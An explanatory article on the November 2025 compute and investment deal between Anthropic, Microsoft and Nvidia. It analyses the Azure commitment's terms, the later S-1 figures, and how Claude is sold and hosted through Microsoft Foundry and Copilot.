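# The November 2025 deal between Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia

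## What the three companies announced on 18 November 2025

On 18 November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude family of AI models, announced a joint deal with Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Microsoft also began offering Claude through Microsoft Foundry, a service that gives businesses access to AI models from several developers. The deal would make two of Anthropic's suppliers its shareholders, an arrangement that critics call circular financing.

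### Compute, clouds and gigawatts

Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. During training, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model each time somebody uses it is called inference. Developers usually want more compute for training because, as Amazon put it in its account of a computing project that serves Anthropic, a model becomes "smarter and more accurate" as the developer uses more compute to train it. Demand for inference grows with the number of users and with what they ask for. Tom's Guide explained in *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* that a coding agent reads files, writes code, runs it and fixes its own mistakes. One request can therefore require many rounds of inference.

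Building this capacity costs more than a young company can easily pay. Industry executives put the price of one gigawatt of AI computing at $20 billion to $25 billion, according to the Khaleej Times' *Microsoft, Nvidia to invest in Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic then hoped to nearly triple its revenue to a rate of about $26 billion a year in 2026, which implies roughly $9 billion a year at the time of the deal. It therefore rents capacity from cloud providers. A provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google builds the data centres, installs the chips, secures the electricity and charges customers for using the machines. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation, and sells them to the cloud providers in complete systems. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia ink $30 billion compute pact* thus described Anthropic as buying Nvidia's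 GPUs "via Microsoft Azure".

The industry measures large blocks of computing capacity by the electric power they can draw. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had plans for 30 gigawatts, which the Khaleej Times compared to the needs of 25 million American homes, so one gigawatt (a billion watts) would supply about 800,000. OpenAI (2025) equated the ten gigawatts it planned with Nvidia to "millions of GPUs", so one gigawatt means hundreds of thousands of chips.

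Power is a sensible measure of computing capacity because it is often what runs short. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview shortly before the deal that the company had no glut of chips and that its biggest problem was getting electricity and building fast enough near it (PC Gamer, *If Microsoft can't source enough electricity to power all the AI GPUs*). In August 2026, eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* still listed powered data centre space among the limits on Azure. However, newer chips do more calculation per watt, so two one-gigawatt contracts can buy quite different amounts of computing.

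### Where each company stood

Anthropic ran Claude mainly on Amazon's and Google's machines. Amazon had invested $8 billion in the company and Google $3 billion, according to CRN Asia's *Amazon-Backed Anthropic inks Microsoft, Nvidia deals*. In late October 2025 Amazon launched Project Rainier, a group of linked American data centres with nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips. Amazon said Anthropic would be using more than a million by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025). Also in October, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

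Anthropic already used Nvidia's chips, so the headline of the November statement, "Anthropic to adopt NVIDIA architecture", could mislead. Anthropic's October announcement, *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, listed Nvidia's GPUs as one of the three kinds of chip it relied on. The November deal would increase the scale of that use, and Nvidia's engineers would now work directly with Anthropic's.

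Microsoft and Nvidia both had major financial interests in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Microsoft (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, valued its holding in OpenAI at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent. Under the agreement it described, dated 28 October, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute and gained the freedom to pursue advanced AI with other partners. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent with OpenAI in September to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

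Microsoft was also a customer of Anthropic before November. On 24 September it had added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, alongside OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2025). In a notice to administrators (2025), Microsoft said that Claude ran outside Microsoft's systems, under Anthropic's terms, and only for organisations that had opted in.

Anthropic's public relationship with Nvidia had been cooler. In August, Fortune (2025) wrote of "the Nvidia camp and the Anthropic camp" in the argument over AI's dangers, and contrasted the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the optimism of Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

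### The terms of the joint statement

Each company published the statement on its own website, and the three versions are nearly identical. The table follows Anthropic's version (2025), which is the fullest, and separates what the companies promised from what they allowed for or hoped to do.

| Subject | Key wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Azure purchase | Anthropic "has committed to purchase $30 billion" | Firm sum |
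| Further capacity | "additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt" | Ceiling, with no minimum |
| Nvidia systems | "initially" up to one gigawatt of Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Ceiling |
| Engineering | The two "will collaborate", "with the goal of" optimizing | Intent |
| Nvidia's investment | "up to $10 billion" | Ceiling |
| Microsoft's investment | "up to $5 billion" | Ceiling |
| Claude in Foundry | Customers "will be able to access" it | Promise without a date |
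| Claude in Copilot | Microsoft "has committed to continuing access" | Firm, with no stated duration |
| Amazon | "remains" primary cloud provider and training partner | Statement of fact, in Anthropic's version only |

The $30 billion is the only sum of money in the statement without "up to" in front of it, and it was more than three times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time. The companies also used the word "committed" for the extra capacity and the investments. But a buyer who commits to contract up to a gigawatt can meet that commitment by contracting a tenth of one, and an investor who commits up to $10 billion can likewise invest much less. The "$15 billion investment" in news reports was the sum of the two investors' maximum amounts.

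Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin are successive generations of Nvidia data centre systems, each combining general-purpose processors with AI chips. Only Grace Blackwell was on the market at the time of the announcement. Nvidia expected to launch Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia, so any capacity Anthropic used before then had to be Grace Blackwell or older.

Anthropic and Nvidia were to collaborate on engineering. They were to tune Anthropic's models for the best possible performance, efficiency and total cost of ownership (the cost of buying and operating the hardware over its life) on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia was to optimize its future chip architectures for Anthropic's workloads. How well a model runs on a chip depends partly on how well engineers fit its calculations to the chip's memory and to the links between chips. A designer who knows which calculations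 a big customer runs most can build the next chip around them. Redmondmag's *Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic Forge Major AI Alliance With Multibillion-Dollar Investments* (2025) inferred joint work on memory bandwidth, networking and software, though the companies named no projects, targets or dates.

Anthropic and Nvidia had both made this kind of arrangement before. Anthropic had been "heavily involved" in designing Amazon's Trainium2, according to SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence*. In September, Nvidia and Anthropic's rival OpenAI had promised to "co-optimize" their plans for models and hardware, which is roughly what Nvidia was now offering Anthropic.

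The companies said Foundry would offer Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They said Claude would become the only frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) on all three of the largest cloud services, which are run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft said Claude would stay in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio. NVIDIA left Microsoft 365 Copilot out of its list without explanation.

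The sentence about Amazon appears only on Anthropic's site, below the video, which suggests that it was Anthropic's own assurance to its largest backer rather than part of the three companies' agreement. The assurance still held in April 2026, when Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years. *Anthropic secures 5 GW of AI compute in expanded $100B AWS deal*, in Converge Digest, listed Amazon as Anthropic's primary platform for training and inference.

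### The reasons the executives gave

Amodei, Nadella and Huang explained the deal in a joint video, which Nadella also posted on his own account. "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other," Nadella said. He said Microsoft would use Anthropic's models, Anthropic would use Microsoft's infrastructure, and the two companies would sell together. He presented the deal as giving Microsoft's customers more choice, said that OpenAI remained a critical partner, and urged the industry to give up "winner-take-all hype".

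Amodei's first reason was distribution. He said Claude would be on all three big clouds, and that Microsoft had a strong reputation with the large organisations Anthropic also wanted to reach. His other reason was capacity, which he said Anthropic would use for training models, supporting Microsoft's products and joint sales. Neither the statement nor Amodei limited the $30 billion to inference processing, although *Microsoft and Anthropic Form Alliance*, a news analysis of the deal, described it that way.

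Huang's case was partly technical. He wanted to run Claude on Grace Blackwell with NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and Durán quoted him in *Microsoft, Nvidia invest in Anthropic in USD30b Azure circular tech tie-up* as "really, really hoping for an order of magnitude speedup". A tenfold gain would lower the cost of each token, the small unit of text developers use to measure and price a model's work. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic Forge ‘Dream Come True’ AI Alliance*, reported that Huang expects this speedup, but he had only expressed a hope, and the statement gives no figure for speed.

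Huang also argued that demand for compute would keep growing. He said developers were getting better models by using more compute in the initial training, in the further training that follows, and in letting a model think for longer before it answers. Better models attract more use, which in turn requires more compute. This is a supplier's forecast, since Huang sells the chips. He also said that selling to large companies takes decades to learn and that Microsoft did it better than anyone.

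Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told reporters that the main feature of the partnership was "to reduce the AI economy's reliance on OpenAI". Outside observers thought this was the most important reason for the deal, but none of the three companies gave it. On this view, Microsoft no longer wanted to depend on one model developer, and Nvidia wanted another large source of demand. The timing supports this view, because the deal came three weeks after Microsoft had won the freedom to work with others, and in the meantime OpenAI had agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon.

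### What the statement left open

The companies did not disclose how long the Azure contract would run, when it would start, which data centres would serve it or what Anthropic would pay per unit of capacity. Redmondmag noted that the companies gave no timetable for installing the full gigawatt or completing the investments. *Microsoft and Anthropic Form Alliance* noted that they also did not disclose whether the investments were optional or depended on Anthropic's performance. The Khaleej Times cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter as saying that Microsoft and Nvidia had both committed to Anthropic's next funding round.

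Even the size of the purchase was unclear. The companies wrote that Anthropic had committed to the $30 billion "and to contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt", which seems to make the gigawatt an addition to the $30 billion purchase. In the next paragraph, on Nvidia, they wrote that Anthropic's "compute commitment will initially be up to one gigawatt", which seems to make the gigawatt the entire initial commitment.

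Reporters and analysts disagreed about how the gigawatt of capacity related to the $30 billion Azure commitment. Shih (2025), in *Anthropic commits to $30b of Microsoft Azure cloud services*, counted up to a gigawatt "on top of" the $30 billion, as did CRN Asia. Durán described the $30 billion as "including" the gigawatt. Ticong treated the gigawatt as an option that Anthropic might never take up, as did TechRadar in *Anthropic buys $30 billion of Azure cloud capability*. Axios, in *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*, counted two gigawatts, one of Azure capacity and "a similar amount" on Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware reported a pledge to help develop an additional gigawatt, but its headline mistakenly named Amazon as the seller.

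The Axios reading is the hardest to defend. The companies described Claude on Azure as "powered by NVIDIA", so the Azure capacity and the Nvidia capacity look like the same machines. In the video, Amodei also described up to one gigawatt as a starting point. The Register, quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic, Microsoft, and Nvidia swap billions in AI deal*, offered a reading that fits both sentences, in which the $30 billion would not pay for a full gigawatt and later contracts would make up the difference.

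Whether The Register's reading is right depends on the price and length of the contract. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), an informal analysis of Anthropic's Google deal, estimates that renting a gigawatt of Google's chips costs about $10 billion a year, and suggests that such chips might cost up to a quarter less than Nvidia's. On those figures, $30 billion would rent a gigawatt of Nvidia systems for two to three years. A later contract suggests a higher price. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay the data centre company Nscale $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts, or about $16 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the $30 billion would last less than two years. Spread over five years, it would rent roughly a third to three fifths of a gigawatt, depending on which price applies, and The Register's reading would be right.

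## The Azure commitment in dollars, gigawatts and contract terms

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose some details of the deal that the three companies had not made public in November 2025, including the length of the Azure contract. Companies make such disclosures in a Form S-1, which they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October 2026 and carries a notice on its cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November and again on 10 November, by which time its commitment to Microsoft had reached as much as $49.2 billion.

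### How a minimum commitment works

A minimum commitment is an amount the customer owes over the life of a contract whether or not it uses the capacity. If a company commits to spending at least $10 billion on cloud services over five years but uses only $8 billion worth, a true-up clause requires it to pay the remaining $2 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports true-ups in Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic also owes Microsoft its minimum regardless of use, but Sean mentions no true-up in that contract, so it is unclear when or how Microsoft would collect a shortfall.

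The customer pays as the supplier builds, powers and hands over each block of capacity, rather than all at the start, so a supplier that delivers late is paid late.

Customers get a better price for committing to buy compute over several years. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. Short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year commitments, according to the amended filing that Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

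The drawback is that Anthropic carries the risk of weak demand, since its own customers have made no matching commitment. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) focuses on this mismatch. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will produce (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

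### The terms of the Microsoft contract

Anthropic and Microsoft signed the agreement in November 2025. Sean gives its terms as they stood in the 2 November amendment. Anthropic owes at least $44.9 billion for the period from November 2026 to June 2033. It can cancel only if Microsoft breaches the agreement or, tranche by tranche, for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

A tranche is a block of capacity that Microsoft delivers separately. If Microsoft had delivered three of five tranches, Anthropic could drop the other two and keep those three. Its minimum would then presumably fall by the price of the cancelled tranches. It is not clear from Sean's account how late a tranche must be before Anthropic can drop it. Amazon's contract is stricter, since Anthropic can leave it only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it.

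The minimum applies for 80 months, starting a full year after the announcement. Spread evenly over that period, $44.9 billion is about $6.7 billion a year and $49.2 billion is about $7.4 billion, compared with $4.5 billion for the original $30 billion. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as Microsoft delivers more tranches.

### From $30 billion to $49.2 billion

The Microsoft commitment hardly changed for most of the contract's first year. On 21 October 2026, Parekh (2026) still put it at $31 billion in *AI*, a newsletter post based on the Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft S-1. Twelve days later, the first amendment raised it to $44.9 billion, and the second amendment added up to $4.3 billion more.

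ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026), citing The Information, attributes the smaller rise to an agreement with Microsoft for new capacity. It puts the new total at $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion, whereas Eastmoney's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026) gives only the higher number. The range suggests that about $2 billion of the addition is an estimate or depends on some condition, so $49.2 billion is best read as an upper figure.

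The jump from $31 billion to $44.9 billion is harder to explain, and its date is uncertain. Sina Finance's *Anthropic 新增约 100 亿美元微软、谷歌云算力采* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added about $10 billion of commitments to Microsoft and Google over the preceding month. But between the two amendments, the two suppliers' figures rose by at most $4.6 billion. The $10 billion fits better if the count begins with the original filing of 26 October. Google's commitment was then $114.5 billion, according to Rijo, and it later rose by $7.1 billion. Adding Microsoft's increase of between $2.3 billion and $4.3 billion gives roughly $9 billion to $11 billion. On that reading, the $44.9 billion was already in the October filing, and either the jump happened earlier or the draft counted the contract differently.

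Neither Parekh nor Sean gives a reason for the jump. Anthropic may have taken up the "additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt" mentioned in the 2025 statement. Sean dates the whole $44.9 billion to the November 2025 agreement, which is consistent with the companies enlarging that contract instead of signing a new one. But they could also have amended it to add capacity that nobody had planned when they signed it, and Anthropic was short of compute for much of 2026. The link to the gigawatt is a guess, because the press accounts of the filings don't connect either rise to it.

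Anthropic might have bought even more capacity if it could. Parekh notes that Anthropic told prospective investors that the large cloud companies would not supply all the capacity it asked for and were coming to see it as a rival.

### What the money buys in gigawatts

Now that Anthropic has disclosed how long the contract runs, a rough conversion from dollars to gigawatts is possible:

capacity = commitment ÷ (price per gigawatt-year × years)

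At an illustrative price of $10 billion to rent one gigawatt of capacity for a year, a gigawatt would cost $66.7 billion over the whole 80-month term (about 6.67 years). The original $30 billion would then pay for 0.45 gigawatts, and $49.2 billion would pay for 0.74.

The true price is probably higher than $10 billion, which is the *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* estimate for Google's chips. That estimate rises to as much as $13.3 billion when adjusted for more expensive Nvidia chips. Anthropic's six-year contract with Nscale works out at $16.3 billion.

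| Price per gigawatt-year | $30 billion buys | $44.9 billion buys | $49.2 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (illustrative) | 0.45 GW | 0.67 GW | 0.74 GW |
| $13.3 billion (Nvidia, upper estimate from 2025) | 0.34 GW | 0.51 GW | 0.55 GW |
| $16.3 billion (Nscale contract, 2026) | 0.28 GW | 0.41 GW | 0.45 GW |

The Nscale price is the closest comparison, because it comes from a contract with the same customer, for Nvidia chips, over nearly the same length of time. But it is only one contract, and Microsoft may charge more or less than Nscale, a young company. At any price in the table, $30 billion would pay for well under a gigawatt for the full term, which suggests that the gigawatt in the announcement went beyond what the $30 billion would buy. Even $49.2 billion would cover a full gigawatt only at $7.4 billion per gigawatt-year or less.

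Construction costs offer a check on these prices. Parekh puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres at $50 billion or more, including chips, buildings, power and networking. To recover $50 billion over 80 months, an owner would have to charge $7.5 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity, interest and any profit. Parekh's estimate is about twice what industry executives were quoting when the deal was announced, and the buildings will outlast the contract, so the owner might be able to charge less. Even so, a full gigawatt for $49.2 billion would probably be a very good bargain.

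These results are averages over the term, and peak capacity could be much higher. If Microsoft added capacity steadily from nothing in November 2026 to one gigawatt in June 2033, the average would be half a gigawatt. That would cost about $33 billion at the lowest price in the table, $44 billion at the middle one and $54 billion at the highest. The current commitment falls within that range, so Anthropic could reach a full gigawatt on Azure near the end of the contract without committing much more money, though it would have that much capacity only briefly.

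A minimum commitment is also a poor guide to price when the capacity in the same deal is a maximum. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years under a deal for up to five gigawatts. Spread over all five gigawatts for ten years, that is $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year, far below any plausible rent. More likely, Amazon will deliver the capacity gradually, and Anthropic will spend more than its minimum if it takes all five gigawatts. The same could be true of its spending on Azure.

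### What Microsoft has delivered

Microsoft and Anthropic do not appear to have named the data centres that serve the contract, or to have disclosed how much capacity was running when the minimum took effect in November 2026. TechInformed listed Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems as planned for the build-out, but the number of each that Microsoft has since installed for Anthropic is not public.

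In late October 2026, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, according to Sean. It is unknown whether Microsoft had set aside any of the late capacity for Anthropic. If it had, the delay would postpone Microsoft's income from the contract and could give Anthropic a right to cancel the affected tranches.

Anthropic might well not use such a right to cancel. In August 2026 it agreed to rent $34.9 billion of servers from Lambda, a smaller cloud company, and Lambda then missed a deadline for the data centre. Sina Finance reported that this allowed Anthropic to cancel the agreement, while ServerNews reported that either party could. Anthropic disclosed the right in the 10 November amendment and said it had no present intention of using it. A right to cancel is worth most when capacity is plentiful and prices are falling.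 Those were not Anthropic's circumstances in the autumn of 2026, when short-term compute was so expensive that a customer cancelling a late block might have had to pay more for a replacement or go without.

Delays are common across the industry. Parekh counts at least 47 large American data centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked during 2026. He also cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35 percent of the planned pipeline is credible. Microsoft has far more money and experience than most of those developers, but it depends in part on capacity rented from companies like them.

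### The contract among Anthropic's other commitments

The $30 billion Azure commitment looked enormous for a company of Anthropic's size in 2025, but a year later it was a small part of what Anthropic owed. The table uses the figures in the 2 November amendment, as Sean and ServerNews report them.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | 14% |
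| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Not given in these reports | 13% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | 12% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | 5% |
| All others | $498.7 billion | Various | 56% |
| Total | $895.4 billion | | 100% |

SpaceX is on the list because its AI business rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, put the contract's reported price in June at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, about twice the yearly average of the Microsoft commitment. The remaining suppliers include Nscale and Lambda. Parekh reports that Anthropic has also agreed to lease more than $160 billion of Google's TPU chips through the chip maker Broadcom.

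Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic then gave it as $895.4 billion in the first amendment and $900.9 billion in the second. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. That total excludes a further purchase of Google computing for 2028 to 2031, which Sean found Anthropic had left out of its table of obligations and had estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion.

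About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less firm, because it belongs to arrangements that a party can already terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The Lambda agreement is probably in that group. Microsoft's undelivered tranches may be too, depending on whether Anthropic can cancel them now or only once they are late.

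In October 2025, OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, about five times what Anthropic has committed, even counting Anthropic's 2026 increases.

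## How Microsoft sells and uses Claude

Microsoft's customers can use Claude in two ways. A business that uses Foundry writes its own software, sends requests from it directly to a Claude model and pays by the token. A business that subscribes to GitHub Copilot (an assistant for programmers), Microsoft 365 Copilot or Copilot Studio (a tool for building AI agents) gets a finished Microsoft product, and Microsoft pays Anthropic for its use of Claude in that product.

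### The Foundry launch in November 2025

Anthropic put the three promised models, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1, on sale in Foundry on the day of the announcement. They were in public preview, meaning customers could use them before the service was considered finished. Anthropic charged its standard prices, which Microsoft listed as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Haiku 4.5, $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4.5, and $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.5 joined them later that month.

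Buying Claude through Microsoft appealed to companies mainly for commercial reasons. Many large companies have committed to spend a minimum amount on Azure, and spending on Claude counted towards that minimum and appeared on the Azure bill. A company could therefore start using Claude without approving a new supplier, a process that Anthropic said could take weeks or months.

During the preview, the models ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure rather than on Azure, according to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's guide for developers. The guide described the preview as "a commercial integration for billing and access through Azure". It did not specify whose machines the models ran on, but Anthropic ran Claude mainly on Amazon's and Google's at the time, so a request sent through Azure may well have been processed in a Microsoft competitor's data centre.

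Anthropic was also the data processor, meaning that it handled customers' data on their behalf. Microsoft managed identity, billing and the interface that received requests, according to *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a question on a Microsoft forum in which a customer summarized the company's documentation. Microsoft classed Claude among "Non-Microsoft Products".

During the preview, customers could at first connect only through two American regions, East US 2 and West US, and by June 2026 through East US 2 and Sweden Central. They could not use Anthropic's tools for processing requests in batches or monitoring compliance. By default, Microsoft limited pay-as-you-go customers to 40 requests and 40,000 tokens a minute on each Opus model. The default limit for the newly released Claude Fable 5 was zero, so those customers had to apply to use it.

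### The move onto Azure in June 2026

Claude became generally available in Foundry on 29 June 2026, just over seven months after the deal. The first two models were Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure*, mistakenly called the second model "Haiku 4".

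Nvidia's *Claude Meets Blackwell Ultra* confirmed that these models ran on GB300 systems in Azure. The GB300 is a later version of Grace Blackwell, which the November statement named, so by June at least some hardware of that kind was serving Claude's customers.

| | Preview, November 2025 | Hosted on Azure, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Anthropic's infrastructure | Nvidia GB300 systems in Azure |
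| Operator of the models | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Data processor | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Sign-in | Access key or Microsoft Entra ID | Access key or Microsoft Entra ID |
| Billing | Azure bill, at token prices | Azure bill, in Claude Consumption Units |
| Counts towards Azure commitment | Yes | Yes, for eligible customers |
| Place of processing | Worldwide | Worldwide or United States only |

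The important changes from the preview were the move to Azure's machines and the option to keep processing inside the United States. Both companies also promoted the single invoice and Azure sign-in through Entra ID, Microsoft's access-control system, but preview customers already had these. Microsoft said Anthropic still operates the models on Azure and provides the service guarantee, so a customer whose Claude service fails has a claim on Anthropic. Customers with sensitive work can arrange for Anthropic to keep none of their prompts or answers, as they could in the preview.

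Anthropic kept the old arrangement as a second option called "Hosted on Anthropic", which customers still need for the strongest models. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* listed 18 models, seven of which could run on Azure: Opus 5.5, 5 and 4.8, Sonnet 5.5 and 5, and Haiku 5.5 and 4.5. The Fable models ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure, as did the Mythos models, which Anthropic offers to a limited set of customers. Of the three launch models, Opus 4.1 was gone, Sonnet 4.5 was due for retirement, and Haiku 4.5 remained in full service.

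Models hosted on Azure also cannot run code in Anthropic's sandbox, store files for reuse or load Agent Skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. Microsoft's launch post in November 2025 had included a section on Skills. Anthropic says it aims to give the two hosting options the same features and models over time.

### Data location and capacity

European customers were the most disappointed. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected their complaints, most of which concerned where Claude processes data. Customers could connect through Sweden, but the "Global Standard" service could process their data anywhere. One consultant said a big Dutch bank had barred Claude in Foundry for this reason. OpenAI's models on Azure were easier to approve because Microsoft ran them itself and could keep the data in the European Union.

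European companies can deploy Claude, but they cannot guarantee that processing stays in Europe, which may effectively rule it out for a bank or a hospital. InfoQ's headline that they "cannot deploy" it is therefore too strong. InfoQ also noted that Anthropic is subject to the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data from American companies. Microsoft is subject to it too, so the act is a weak reason to prefer OpenAI's models on Azure. The lack of a European data zone is the better objection. In late November 2026, Anthropic's guide still listed only worldwide or American processing, although Anthropic had promised Foundry in Europe for 2026.

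Data handling seems to have improved for customers. In July, InfoQ warned that content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems could leave Azure for review. According to the November guide, flagged content is stored on Azure, and only data without prompts or answers, such as billing records and safety scores, goes to Anthropic's systems outside Azure.

Two users told InfoQ that they still had to request capacity through a form and hope for approval, which they did not expect of a finished product. By contrast, the software-testing company Momentic said it was serving millions of tokens a minute through Foundry. Microsoft and Anthropic chose that testimonial for their announcements, so it is weak evidence of how long customers usually wait for capacity.

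### Claude in Microsoft's own products

Microsoft turned to Anthropic because Copilot was not good enough. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that it was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, according to Parekh, who drew on reporting by The Information. Charles Lamanna, a senior executive who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, an idea he said was "heresy" at the time.

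By the time of the November deal, Claude powered Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that carries out long research tasks. Customers could also use Claude to build their own agents in Copilot Studio. Microsoft had added Claude, in preview, to an Excel mode that builds and edits spreadsheets.

These products raised the same worry about data as Foundry. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) said it was unclear how many of the controls in Purview, Microsoft's data governance software, could cover processing by another company. Microsoft later brought most of this use under its own terms, with Anthropic as its subcontractor, and switched some Claude models on by default. It made an exception for preview models whose data Anthropic insists on keeping. Microsoft's guide *Anthropic Models in Microsoft Online Services* says that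 Anthropic processes data for those models independently and that customers must always enable them separately.

Microsoft had the same concern about its own use of Claude. In June 2026 it limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's new data retention requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

Microsoft promised to keep Claude in the Copilot products but did not commit to using any particular amount. In July, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* that Microsoft was replacing both companies' models with its own to save money. In October, Parekh described a system that sends each Copilot task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, so the replacement was at most partial. Anthropic's income from Copilot therefore depends on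 how often Microsoft's software sends tasks to Claude, and Microsoft has a financial reason to use its own models whenever they are good enough.

### The only frontier model on all three clouds

The claim that Claude would be the only frontier model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was reasonable in November 2025. Microsoft said at the same time that Azure was the only cloud with both Claude and OpenAI's frontier models. Amazon and Google already sold Claude, so Microsoft's statement implies that neither sold OpenAI's frontier models. Google's Gemini was not sold through Amazon or Microsoft.

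The claim that Claude was the only frontier model available on all three clouds depended on reading "frontier" narrowly and "available" loosely. The companies never defined "frontier". Any cloud provider can host an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to run, so the claim held only if no such model counted as frontier. Until June 2026, "available on" Azure meant only that Claude was sold there, because it did not yet run on Azure for Foundry's customers.

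Claude is still available on all three clouds. It is uncertain whether it is still the only frontier model available on all three, because that depends on where OpenAI and Google sell their models. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft repeated that claim when they announced general availability. The omission is weak evidence that the claim had stopped being true, but it is a good reason to read the claim as applying only to November 2025.

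The company that acts as data processor for Claude also varies by cloud. Amazon does so on its Bedrock service and Google does so for the version it manages, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor. A company that has approved Claude on Amazon's cloud may therefore need a new legal review to use the same model on Microsoft's.

### More choice for buyers, and more to decide

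Microsoft gained a second leading supplier of AI models and so depended less on OpenAI. Gao (2026), in *Behind Microsoft's AI strategy to sharpen platform edge*, wrote that Microsoft no longer aimed to build the single best model and wanted to be the place where customers choose among many. Anthropic gained access to Azure's business customers and to Microsoft's sales force. Microsoft let its Azure salespeople count Claude sales towards their targets. The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers* called this unusual for another company's product.

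Some analysts doubted that the deal would make things easier for buyers. Schuman (2025), in *The latest Microsoft AI deal highlights tight links in AI supply chain*, interviewed several for Network World the day after the announcement. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argued that a company choosing a model now also chooses a type of hardware, a cloud and a pattern of costs, so more models mean more complexity. Alvin Nguyen of Forrester advised companies not to rely on any single supplier, but warned that moving data out of a cloud is expensive.

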